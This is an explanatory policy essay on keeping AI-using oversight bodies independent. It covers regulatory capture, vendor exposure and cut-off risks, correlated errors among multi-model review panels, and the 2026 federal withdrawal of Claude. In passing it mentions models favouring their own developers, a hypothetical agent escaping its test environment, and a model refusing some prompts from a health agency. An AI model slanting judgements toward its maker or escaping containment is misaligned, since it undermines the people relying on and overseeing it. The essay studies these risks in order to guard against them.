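# Institutional designs for keeping AI-using oversight bodies independent

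## What independence means for an oversight body that uses AI

An oversight body is an institution that checks others, such as a regulator, court, public auditor, inspectorate or news organisation. Its findings carry weight largely because the people it checks do not control them. Many oversight bodies now do part of their work with AI models, above all large language models, which read and write text and underlie products such as ChatGPT. A few companies train the most capable models. For some oversight bodies, those companies are also overseen firms, meaning companies that the body supervises, judges, audits or reports on. Such a body may use a company's own product to investigate it.

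Most known uses are modest. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, was using machine learning by 2020 to monitor companies and pick out those that behave unlike their peers, according to Brookings' *The case for placing AI at the heart of digitally robust financial regulation*. Machine learning appeals to regulators because they receive so much data. In 2019 the governor of the Bank of England said the bank received 65 billion items a year from the companies it oversees.

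In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK First-tier Tribunal had to decide which documents the tax authority must hand over in eleven appeals worth about £15 million. McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, checked the summaries, did no legal research with the tool, and disclosed all this in the decision. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), a public auditor, used an AI tool to analyse an OECD survey of the country's economy and find subjects for an audit on the cost of living. This identified three subjects, which were public infrastructure, educational outcomes and market competition.

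*Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet with AI functions for the newspaper's reporters. A reporter uploads a set of records and applies a "recipe", such as extracting quotations or sorting items by topic. The results appear in a new column, labelled with a reminder to verify them. Some of the newspaper's AI-assisted investigations concern AI companies. It used AI to map themes in more than 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, and ran two image-recognition models over 525,000 images to measure how much sexualised imagery of women the chatbot Grok was putting on X.

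These uses differ in how easily a person can catch a mistake. McNall had the papers at hand and could compare them with the summary. When software picks out unusual firms or promising audit topics, staff get nothing to check about the ones it passes over.

Officially, none of this changes who is accountable for the result. *AI in Regulation*, guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, holds the legally authorised decision-makers accountable, not the tool or the vendor. McNall took the same view of the tax decision. But a person can remain fully responsible for a finding and still have lost some control over how it was reached.

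### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists have long separated the independence that a statute grants from the independence a regulator has in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, set out indicators for both. The legal indicators cover how long the agency's head serves, who appoints and can dismiss them, where the budget comes from, who can overturn decisions, and which powers the agency holds. For independence in practice, they ask whether the agency forms its own preferences and can act on them. The signs include how often staff move to and from the industry, how often the agency and the industry meet, and whether the agency has enough money and a suitable organisation.

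Across 16 European regulators, legal independence from politicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in practical independence, and the link was not statistically significant. The sample was small, so a moderate link could have been missed. Still, Germany's financial regulator came out as more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's as less independent.

Gilardi and Maggetti had no indicator for software in 2010, but one of their findings is still relevant to it. The regulators most independent of industry in practice were those that participated intensively in European networks of regulators, where they could get expertise and information from one another. Practical independence seems to depend on being able to learn from sources outside the industry. An overseer needs information, people who can interpret it and, increasingly, tools that the overseen firm does not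 control.

The law has come close to this point once, in *Commission v Austria* (2012), when the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the staffing of Austria's data protection commission. By law, the commission's members took instructions from no one, but the Federal Chancellery, which the commission supervised, provided its equipment and staff. The Court rejected Austria's argument that freedom from instructions was enough, because EU law also ruled out indirect influence. The members held other jobs and so relied heavily on the staff, who answered to the Chancellery. The Chancellor's right to be informed at any time was a separate breach, because it was unconditional and covered every aspect of the commission's work.

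The Court did not require proof that anyone had interfered. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2012), which supported the Commission in the case, drew the same rule from an earlier judgment against Germany, where the mere risk of outside influence was enough. Under the ruling, a ministry may still fund and equip a watchdog, as long as this leaves the watchdog free to act.

A language model supplied by an AI company resembles the staff supplied by the Chancellery. In both cases, busy officials rely on help from a party they oversee, and that party may be able to see all their work. But the judgment interpreted one directive, which required "complete independence" specifically of data protection authorities, and it concerned a government that had line management over human staff. A court might well treat a software contract differently.

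### Capture, with and without intent

Regulatory capture is the usual name for a regulator's loss of independence to industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the result or process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or with a new policy and agency, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it should. They require intent because they think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they accept that their definition will miss some cases.

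Other scholars describe a form of capture that needs no intent. Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, considers honest financial regulators who want to do their job. Markets have become too complex for them to understand unaided, so they turn to the banks for information and gradually adopt the banks' picture of the market. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, found a related mechanism in environmental rule-making. US agencies must consider everything that interested parties send them. The parties with the most resources send the most, poorer groups drop out, and outcomes shift in favour of those who remain, even if nobody set out to manipulate anything. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar case about digital technology. It lists AI among the sectors most prone to capture because the technology moves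 fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from those firms.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), however, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, and found no sign that industry was swamping regulators with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. This is reassuring about comments, which anyone can read and answer, but less so about a model's summary on an official's screen, which a rival or a campaign group will probably never see.

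None of these studies measured dependence on AI tools, so extending their findings from information to tools is an inference, though it seems sound. A firm influences what officials read by supplying information. If it supplies the model, it influences how they read everything, including what its critics send in. It could do this unintentionally, in which case Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture. It is more useful to judge independence by the finding than by the firm's motive. An oversight body has an independent view if it can reach and publish a finding that the overseen firm could not have shaped, foreseen or blocked through the AI used to reach it.

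### What happens to a case file

When an official uploads a case file to a commercial AI assistant and asks for a summary, several parties influence the answer.

The developer is the company or institute that trained the model. It chose the training text and which kinds of answer to reward, and so fixed the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The vendor, which sells the oversight body access to the model, may be a different company. For example, Microsoft sells Copilot, which has run largely on OpenAI's models. Some oversight bodies turn to developers other than the big companies. In *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits*, the Bulgarian National Audit Office presented an assistant, still in training, that a research institute at Sofia University had developed for the office's auditors.

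Unless the oversight body runs the model on its own machines, the file goes to a host, a data centre that belongs to the vendor, the developer or a cloud company. Software there typically adds the vendor's standing instructions, which the official usually cannot see, and the model answers using the instructions, the question and the file together. Whoever controls the host can also block answers to one type of question, one customer or a whole country.

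The model behind the product can change too. A vendor can substitute a newer version, rewrite the standing instructions or tighten a filter, often without any sign on the official's screen. A file sent in March and again in September may go through two different models under the same product name. An official who wants to know in September why the March summary left something out may be unable to reproduce that summary.

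The host's computers also process the question and the answer, and may keep a log of both. The contract sets how long the log is kept and who may read it, but a contractual promise not to read the log does not make the host unable to read it. McNall wrote that what judges enter into Copilot from their official accounts "remains secure and private" and does not become public. The decision did not address what Microsoft itself retains. That hardly matters in a dispute between taxpayers and the tax authority, but it would matter a good deal to a competition authority preparing a case against Microsoft, because even the number and timing of questions about one product might reveal the investigation.

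Finally, the official reads the summary, perhaps instead of the file. After several years of this, the official may lose some skill at reading such files.

Five risks to independence follow from these steps:

- Slant is a model's tendency to treat some party more favourably than others, which it can acquire in training or from standing instructions, and tests have found that some models favour their own developers.
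- Shared error is a mistake that models or people make at the same time although their job was to check one another, as when a firm writes its report and the regulator reads it with the same model.
- Cut-off is the loss of access to a model through a decision by its vendor, its developer or a government.
- Exposure is the vendor's ability to see what the oversight body asks, and so what it is investigating.
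- Lost skill is a decline in the staff's ability to do the work without AI.

Slant and some shared errors can shape a finding, exposure lets the firm predict it, and cut-off can block it. Lost skill has none of these effects directly, but it makes the other risks much harder to escape, because staff who cannot work without the model cannot check it or stop using it.

### Ministers as well as vendors

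Oversight bodies need independence from governments as well as companies. Governments fund most oversight bodies, appoint their heads and are often among the institutions those bodies check. According to OECD figures in The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), about a quarter of regulators need the executive's permission to recruit, and over a quarter can have their budgets changed during the year without the legislature's approval. AI gives governments another means of control, because they can withdraw a model that an oversight body relies on. In 2026, the US government withdrew Anthropic's model Claude from federal agencies that were using it.

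Protecting an oversight body from a vendor can therefore make it more dependent on a minister. If a ministry hosts a model for all the agencies under it, no company sees the agencies' questions, but the ministry may, which puts it in a position like the Austrian Chancellor's. How bad this is depends on whom the body oversees. A regulator of AI companies might accept the arrangement, but an audit office that examines the ministry's own spending should not.

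### An invented regulator, and two questions

An invented example helps in comparing the risks. A regulator of AI companies has 40 reviewers. Companies must report incidents to it, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment, and it receives 10,000 reports a year. Each reviewer handles 250 of them, or slightly more than one per working day. The reviewers use a commercial model to summarise each report, find similar ones and propose a severity grade. The model's developer sells the regulator access directly and also submits 600 of the 10,000 reports.

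If the model's slant leads reviewers to grade one in twenty of those 600 reports too mildly, that is 30 reports a year, or 0.3% of the total. If the regulator rechecked 500 reports at random, it would find one or two of the 30 on average, and would probably attribute them to chance. Rechecking all 600 would take 2.4 reviewers a full year, even working with AI. Exposure extends to the other 9,400 reports, many of them from the developer's competitors, because the developer could in principle see what the regulator asks about them. A cut-off would affect all 10,000 reports on the same day.

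Any design meant to keep such a body independent should be judged by two criteria, whether a real body with roughly this staff and budget could afford it and keep it running, and which of the five risks it reduces. A design can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. For example, if the regulator trained its own frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, no vendor could read its questions or switch it off, but a body with 40 reviewers could never pay for it.

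## Using models from several vendors

The invented regulator gets every summary and proposed grade from one company's model. It could also buy models from other companies and form a model panel, in which several models examine the same case separately and people compare their answers. Panels are cheap to set up and make slant easier to spot. They protect less against shared error than their size suggests, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

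### How a model panel works

Each model receives the same incident report and instructions in a separate session. No model receives another's answer, which it might copy. The software records which model gave each answer, then applies a rule to combine the answers. A majority rule treats a report as serious if most models grade it as serious. A more cautious rule sends the report to a reviewer if any model grades it as serious.

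Reviewers then spend most of their time on the reports on which the models disagreed. They should read each of these reports before looking at the models' answers, because once they have seen the answers, their own errors are no longer independent of the models' errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes this point about people who check AI-written software.

Suppose 500 of the regulator's 10,000 reports describe violations, and one model misses 10% of them, or 50. If a second model is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, only 5 violations, or 1%, will get past both. In practice, the two models' errors usually overlap a good deal. The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely the errors are related, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

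Ghanem uses the covariance between two models' failures to show why a checker from another company may still not be independent. The chance that both models fail is the product of their failure rates plus this covariance. If each model misses 10% of violations, the covariance is ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.4, the chance that both miss a violation is 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6%, so 23 of every 500 violations get through.

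The second model still helps, catching 27 of the 50 violations that the first one missed, but it would have caught 45 if the models' errors were independent. The cautious rule also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 harmless reports, with the same correlation between their errors, one model raises 950 false alarms a year and the pair raises about 1,460, or 37 for each reviewer.

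### The effective number of reviewers

For larger panels, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers. With k reviewers, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from survey statistics, where it accounts for pollsters learning less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. If k reviewers' errors have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single reviewer. For n independent reviewers, it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

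Three models at ρ = 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent reviewers. Ten models at ρ = 0.396 count as 10/4.56, or about 2.2. Adding more models can't raise the count above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 at ρ = 0.4.

The formula assumes that all the reviewers are about equally reliable and all the pairs about equally correlated, which is rarely quite true. It also describes averages, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It does not show how often every model on the panel misses the same thing either, which is probably what an oversight body cares about most.

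Suppose the regulator adds a third model that also misses 10% of violations, with ρ = 0.4 between every pair. The effective number is now 1.7. But the third model might catch all 23 violations that the first two both missed, or none of them, and the pairwise correlations would be the same either way.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this limitation in general for panels of three or more and measured how much it matters. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), whereas estimates based on the pairwise correlations were 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the comparison, but shared failures above the estimated rate are worrying for anyone who relies on a big panel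 to catch everything.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

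More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since the questions good models still get wrong are likely to be those with one very plausible wrong answer. Even so, an oversight body that buys the best model from each company should expect a fairly uniform panel. The newest models in this comparison date from 2024.

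Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model to mark another's work. They treated the answers of each provider's best model as correct and scored the other models against them. This overrated weaker models, because the judge accepted wrong answers that it shared, and underrated stronger ones, because the judge rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges inflated scores especially for models from their own provider. A regulator that used one company's model to test another's could therefore get the ranking wrong without any bias for or against either company.

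Several studies from 2026 measured ρ directly. Kohli gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the equivalent number of independent reviewers rose only to 2.7.

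The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation was 0.77, and it hardly changed when the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were excluded. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

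The error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if neither had influenced the other.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Running more copies did not improve accuracy, as a simulated market of 40 agents did no better than a market of five or a single agent. Ten different models are clearly better than one model asked ten times, but they are still not worth much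 more than two independent reviewers. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions because people get them wrong may well inflate the correlation.

Hossain and colleagues tested the newest models for which there are figures. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons about safety, accuracy fell to about 71% and the models' errors were slightly more correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for small models estimating quantities.

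| Study | Models | Task | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 from 7 families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 (Spiro's text gives about 1.3) |
| Begin and colleagues | Small models from 4 families | Common misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.2 for a panel of ten |
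| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Small models | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.65 for a panel of thirty |

None of these tasks is regulatory work, and the figures vary too much to apply any one of them to incident reports. Still, a correlation close to zero there would be surprising.

### Choosing the members

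Brand names seem to be a poor guide to how two models will err on a given kind of case. In Kohli's data, keeping only the best model from each of the seven families slightly reduced variety, lowering the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between versions of Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, while most of the other models it tested had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

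One reason models from different vendors can make the same mistakes is that they may share a hidden ancestor. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and they don't always disclose it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes the lineage of modern models as "already deeply entangled" and presents a test for distillation. The test compares a suspect model with a reference, such as an earlier model from the same family, to detect a shift towards the suspected teacher. An oversight body could run it without the vendor's help, because it only requires querying the models. Even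 two models with no such link have probably learned from much of the same public text.

The better approach is to measure the correlation on the body's own cases. The regulator would collect old reports whose correct grade its staff have settled, run every candidate model on them and compare the mistakes. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted cases to choose a voting rule, but measuring ρ takes more. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 cases, with models that were wrong roughly a third of the time. Models that are wrong a tenth of the time would need 600 or 700 cases to produce the same number of errors, and the regulator would have to repeat the exercise when a vendor changed its model.

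Comparing how models write may be a cheaper first screening. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. If one model's text helps to compress another's, the two share patterns of writing. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they tested whether these shared patterns predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

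Less similar pairs of models did share fewer failures, though the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning. Shared failure was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar ones. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The method requires no cases with known answers, which makes it attractive to a small body, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way performs better.

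Another option is to mix strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five of the small models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. This gain is less useful than it appears, because the small models were right only 66% of the time, and even random guesses would be independent of the other models' answers. On the main dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. The mixed panel did better on the safety comparisons, with 71.3% against 68.0%. An oversight body should want models that are both accurate and different from one another, but such models are hard to find.

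### What disagreement is good for

Even if all this is true, panels can still be useful, mainly for showing people where to look. I think this is the best argument for them. If two models give different grades to the same report, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the value of ρ. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right in 90.9% of the cases where all nine models agreed and in 63.1% of the cases where they didn't, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the cases where the models disagreed.

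In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four distinguished supporters from opponents with 93% to 96% accuracy, but they sorted the comments into very different themes, from an average of 137 for one model to 237 for another. An agency that used a single model and checked only its accuracy would not have noticed this difference. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a human annotator who saw the models' labels often revised their own to something that none of the models had proposed. Although this was a small sample with only one annotator, it suggests that using several models can prompt reviewers to think of new interpretations as well as help them sort comments.

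Disagreement between models could also expose slant. In the running example, the developer's model grades 30 of its maker's 600 reports too mildly. A rival's model is unlikely to share that leniency, so the two would disagree more often on this developer's reports than on everyone else's, and the regulator could detect this by comparing the rates. The regulator would still need people to decide which model was right, since the rival's model might be too harsh on a competitor. Deliberate tests can expose slant more directly.

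Agreement among the models is still weak evidence that a verdict is correct. In Kohli's study, about 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the about 0.02% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. If reviewers checked only disputed reports, they would never find the mistakes that all the models share, so they also need to check a random sample of the undisputed ones.

### What a panel costs

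Computing is a small part of the cost of using several models. Spiro paid $20 to $30 for three models' forecasts on 568 questions, or about 1.5 cents per forecast. At that price, three models could read the regulator's 10,000 reports for about $440. Incident reports are longer than forecasting questions, but even at 50 times the price the total would be $22,000 a year, far less than the salaries of 40 reviewers.

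Staff time costs more. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) used AI to pick out passages for expert review on 56,198 web pages. Two models agreed on 75.8% of the 182 flagged cases on which they were compared. If the regulator's models disagreed as often, about 2,400 reports a year would need a closer look, or 60 per reviewer. The models would probably disagree less often on ordinary reports than on cases already flagged as doubtful. The regulator would also have to negotiate, secure and monitor several contracts, although a second vendor would give it a backup if the first cut it off.

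The most serious drawback is that three outside vendors could see the regulator's questions instead of one. Using the second model only for the 600 reports from the first developer would reduce the volume, but it would send those reports to one of that developer's rivals. A panel can avoid this exposure only if the additional models run on computers that the regulator controls.

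## Keeping access when a vendor or a government withdraws a model

An oversight body with two vendors can fall back on one if it loses the other. In early 2026, several US regulators lost access to a model within days because of a dispute they were not part of. The clearest account of how this affected staff comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can be sold.

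### How the FDA lost Claude

In 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an internal AI tool meant to speed up its reviews. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* cites a report by the news site Stat that Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. By early 2026 Elsa also offered Google's Gemini.

On Friday, 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. The following Monday, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, emailed employees that they could no longer log in to Claude through its systems. The email directed them to the department's other approved tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. HHS also told employees that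 day to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This exercise is sensible, but it is much more useful before a cut-off than during one.

Elsa changed more gradually. Just after the email, Claude still worked inside it, and a banner on an internal FDA website said that Gemini would become the main model. The FDA doesn't seem to have gone without a language model at any point, probably because Elsa already included two.

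One FDA employee, whom NOTUS did not name, still thought the loss was serious. The employee called Claude by far the most useful of the available tools for study reviews, regulatory writing and programming, and doubted that Gemini could analyze scientific reports in depth. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee said the decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee made this prediction as the switch began, and nobody has published figures on whether FDA reviews became slower or worse.

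Other oversight bodies acted just as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, told staff to make Claude inaccessible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model the day after Trump's order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform that many agencies share. The order also affected regulators through their suppliers. One company switched from Claude to a competing model to keep serving an FDA contract.

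### The dispute and where the lawsuits stand

The dispute was about military use, not drug reviews. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The government argued that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations. It also said that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version of the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

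Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the order. GSA then put Anthropic's models back on its own services and purchasing lists. Its statement did not mention HHS or the FDA, and the injunction did not require any agency to resume using Claude. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She ruled for HHS and the Securities and Exchange Commission on one other claim because the record showed that they had taken only interim steps and had not made a final decision.

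In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

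The two rulings can coexist. Lin's protects Anthropic from a government-wide ban imposed as punishment, while the other lets the Pentagon exclude the company from its own purchases. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes, but her critics think she undervalued that freedom. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a military that depends on an AI vendor faces uncertainty if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. An oversight body could have the same complaint about its vendor, and could also object, as Anthropic did, to a punitive government ban.

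### Export controls and sanctions

A government can also withdraw a model by acting on the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A regulator that had just moved its work to one of those models would have needed another model for 19 days. The invented regulator would receive about 520 incident reports in that time, or 13 per reviewer.

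In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, which leaves open what happened to Khan's own account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. A court that used a US company's AI model would face the same risk.

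### What is quick to replace and what is slow

Changing the model itself is quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, who calls the swap simple. The rest takes longer, because technicians have to disconnect each program from the old model and connect it to the new one, which also needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. By June, more than three months after the order, the department's technology chief put the transition at about two-thirds complete, with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk.

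Retraining people may be the hardest part of switching models. Users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers to double-check, and Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. She expects the early stages to bring a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and miss what it fails to flag.

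This could happen to the invented regulator even if the replacement were just as accurate, and comparing the two models' accuracy would not reveal it. In the two-model panel described earlier, each model missed 50 violations a year, but only 23 of those were the same. After a switch, the new model would miss 27 violations that the old one used to catch, and reviewers would have had no reason to look for them.

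To find such gaps, the regulator has to revalidate the new model on old reports with settled grades, as it would when choosing a panel. At the earlier generous estimate of 75 cents a report, testing 650 reports would cost about $500. Studying the new mistakes, rewriting prompts and warning reviewers would take much longer than running the test. The total cost to a real agency is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might ask.

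### A standby vendor

Most of the delay comes from approval, reconnection and training, and an oversight body can do much of that work in advance. It can sign a contract with a second vendor, get security approval for a standby model, connect the model to its own software and test it on settled cases. It should then give the standby a small share of live work so that staff learn how it behaves. If the invented regulator used the standby for 5% of its reports, each reviewer would see about a dozen of those a year, which is probably too few. Staff would learn more if a few reviewers at a time used the standby full-time, in rotation.

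The events of 2026 offer some support for approving alternative models in advance. HHS had approved alternatives and the FDA had one running inside Elsa, so staff could switch within days. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to be in use, and the department gave itself six months to switch. Classified systems are harder to change in any case, so the longer timeline may not be due only to the lack of alternatives.

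A standby product protects an oversight body against almost any decision by its first vendor, provided the standby doesn't depend on that vendor's model or data centres. Microsoft's Copilot would therefore be a poor standby for ChatGPT.

How well a standby model protects against a government order depends on whom the order names. Trump's order named one company, and switching to another was enough. Sanctions on the oversight body could stop every vendor in the sanctioning country from serving it, which is a strong reason to choose a standby from another country. A broad order from the body's own government could rule out foreign vendors too. The remaining option would be a model running on the body's own computers, which nobody could withdraw remotely.

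### Contract terms

Contracts deal with the ways of losing a model that are probably more common, such as a vendor retiring it, raising the price or going out of business. *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators on what to put in these contracts.

Its list includes data portability and access to outputs that a vendor's system generates from the agency's data. A regulator should keep its prompts, settled cases, past answers and notes on known errors in ordinary files outside the vendor's platform. Prompts that staff tuned for one model may work less well on another, so portability saves only part of the effort that the FDA employee feared losing. The settled cases are probably the most valuable files, because the regulator needs them to tell whether the new model is any good.

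The ministry also recommends exit and transition plans, and knowledge transfer if the relationship ends. An exit clause should specify how long the vendor must keep the old model running, who pays for that, and how the vendor will return or delete the agency's data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An exit clause makes that kind of help a contractual duty, even if the vendor and the agency are in a dispute.

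Price protection matters because a price rise can end access as surely as a refusal. The ministry warns that prices for frontier models can change considerably, and suggests limits on increases or a right to leave the contract. At 75 cents a report, one model costs the invented regulator $7,500 a year. A tenfold increase would raise this to $75,000, perhaps as much as a reviewer costs. A regulator without a tested alternative would have little choice but to pay it.

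The ministry's list covers updates and decommissioning but sets no minimum notice period. Regulators should add one, requiring the vendor to give warning before it retires a model, replaces it or tightens its filters. The period should be at least as long as the body needs to approve and revalidate a substitute. The requirement should cover filters because a vendor can withhold some of a model's answers without withdrawing the model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court record contains no sign of malice. A regulator investigating dangerous uses of AI could easily meet similar refusals.

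All these terms bind the vendor, but a vendor under a government order will obey the order. Portable files still help then, because the oversight body already has them, but a notice period doesn't. Trump's order included a phase-out, yet HHS employees had little time because their department cut off direct access on the next working day.

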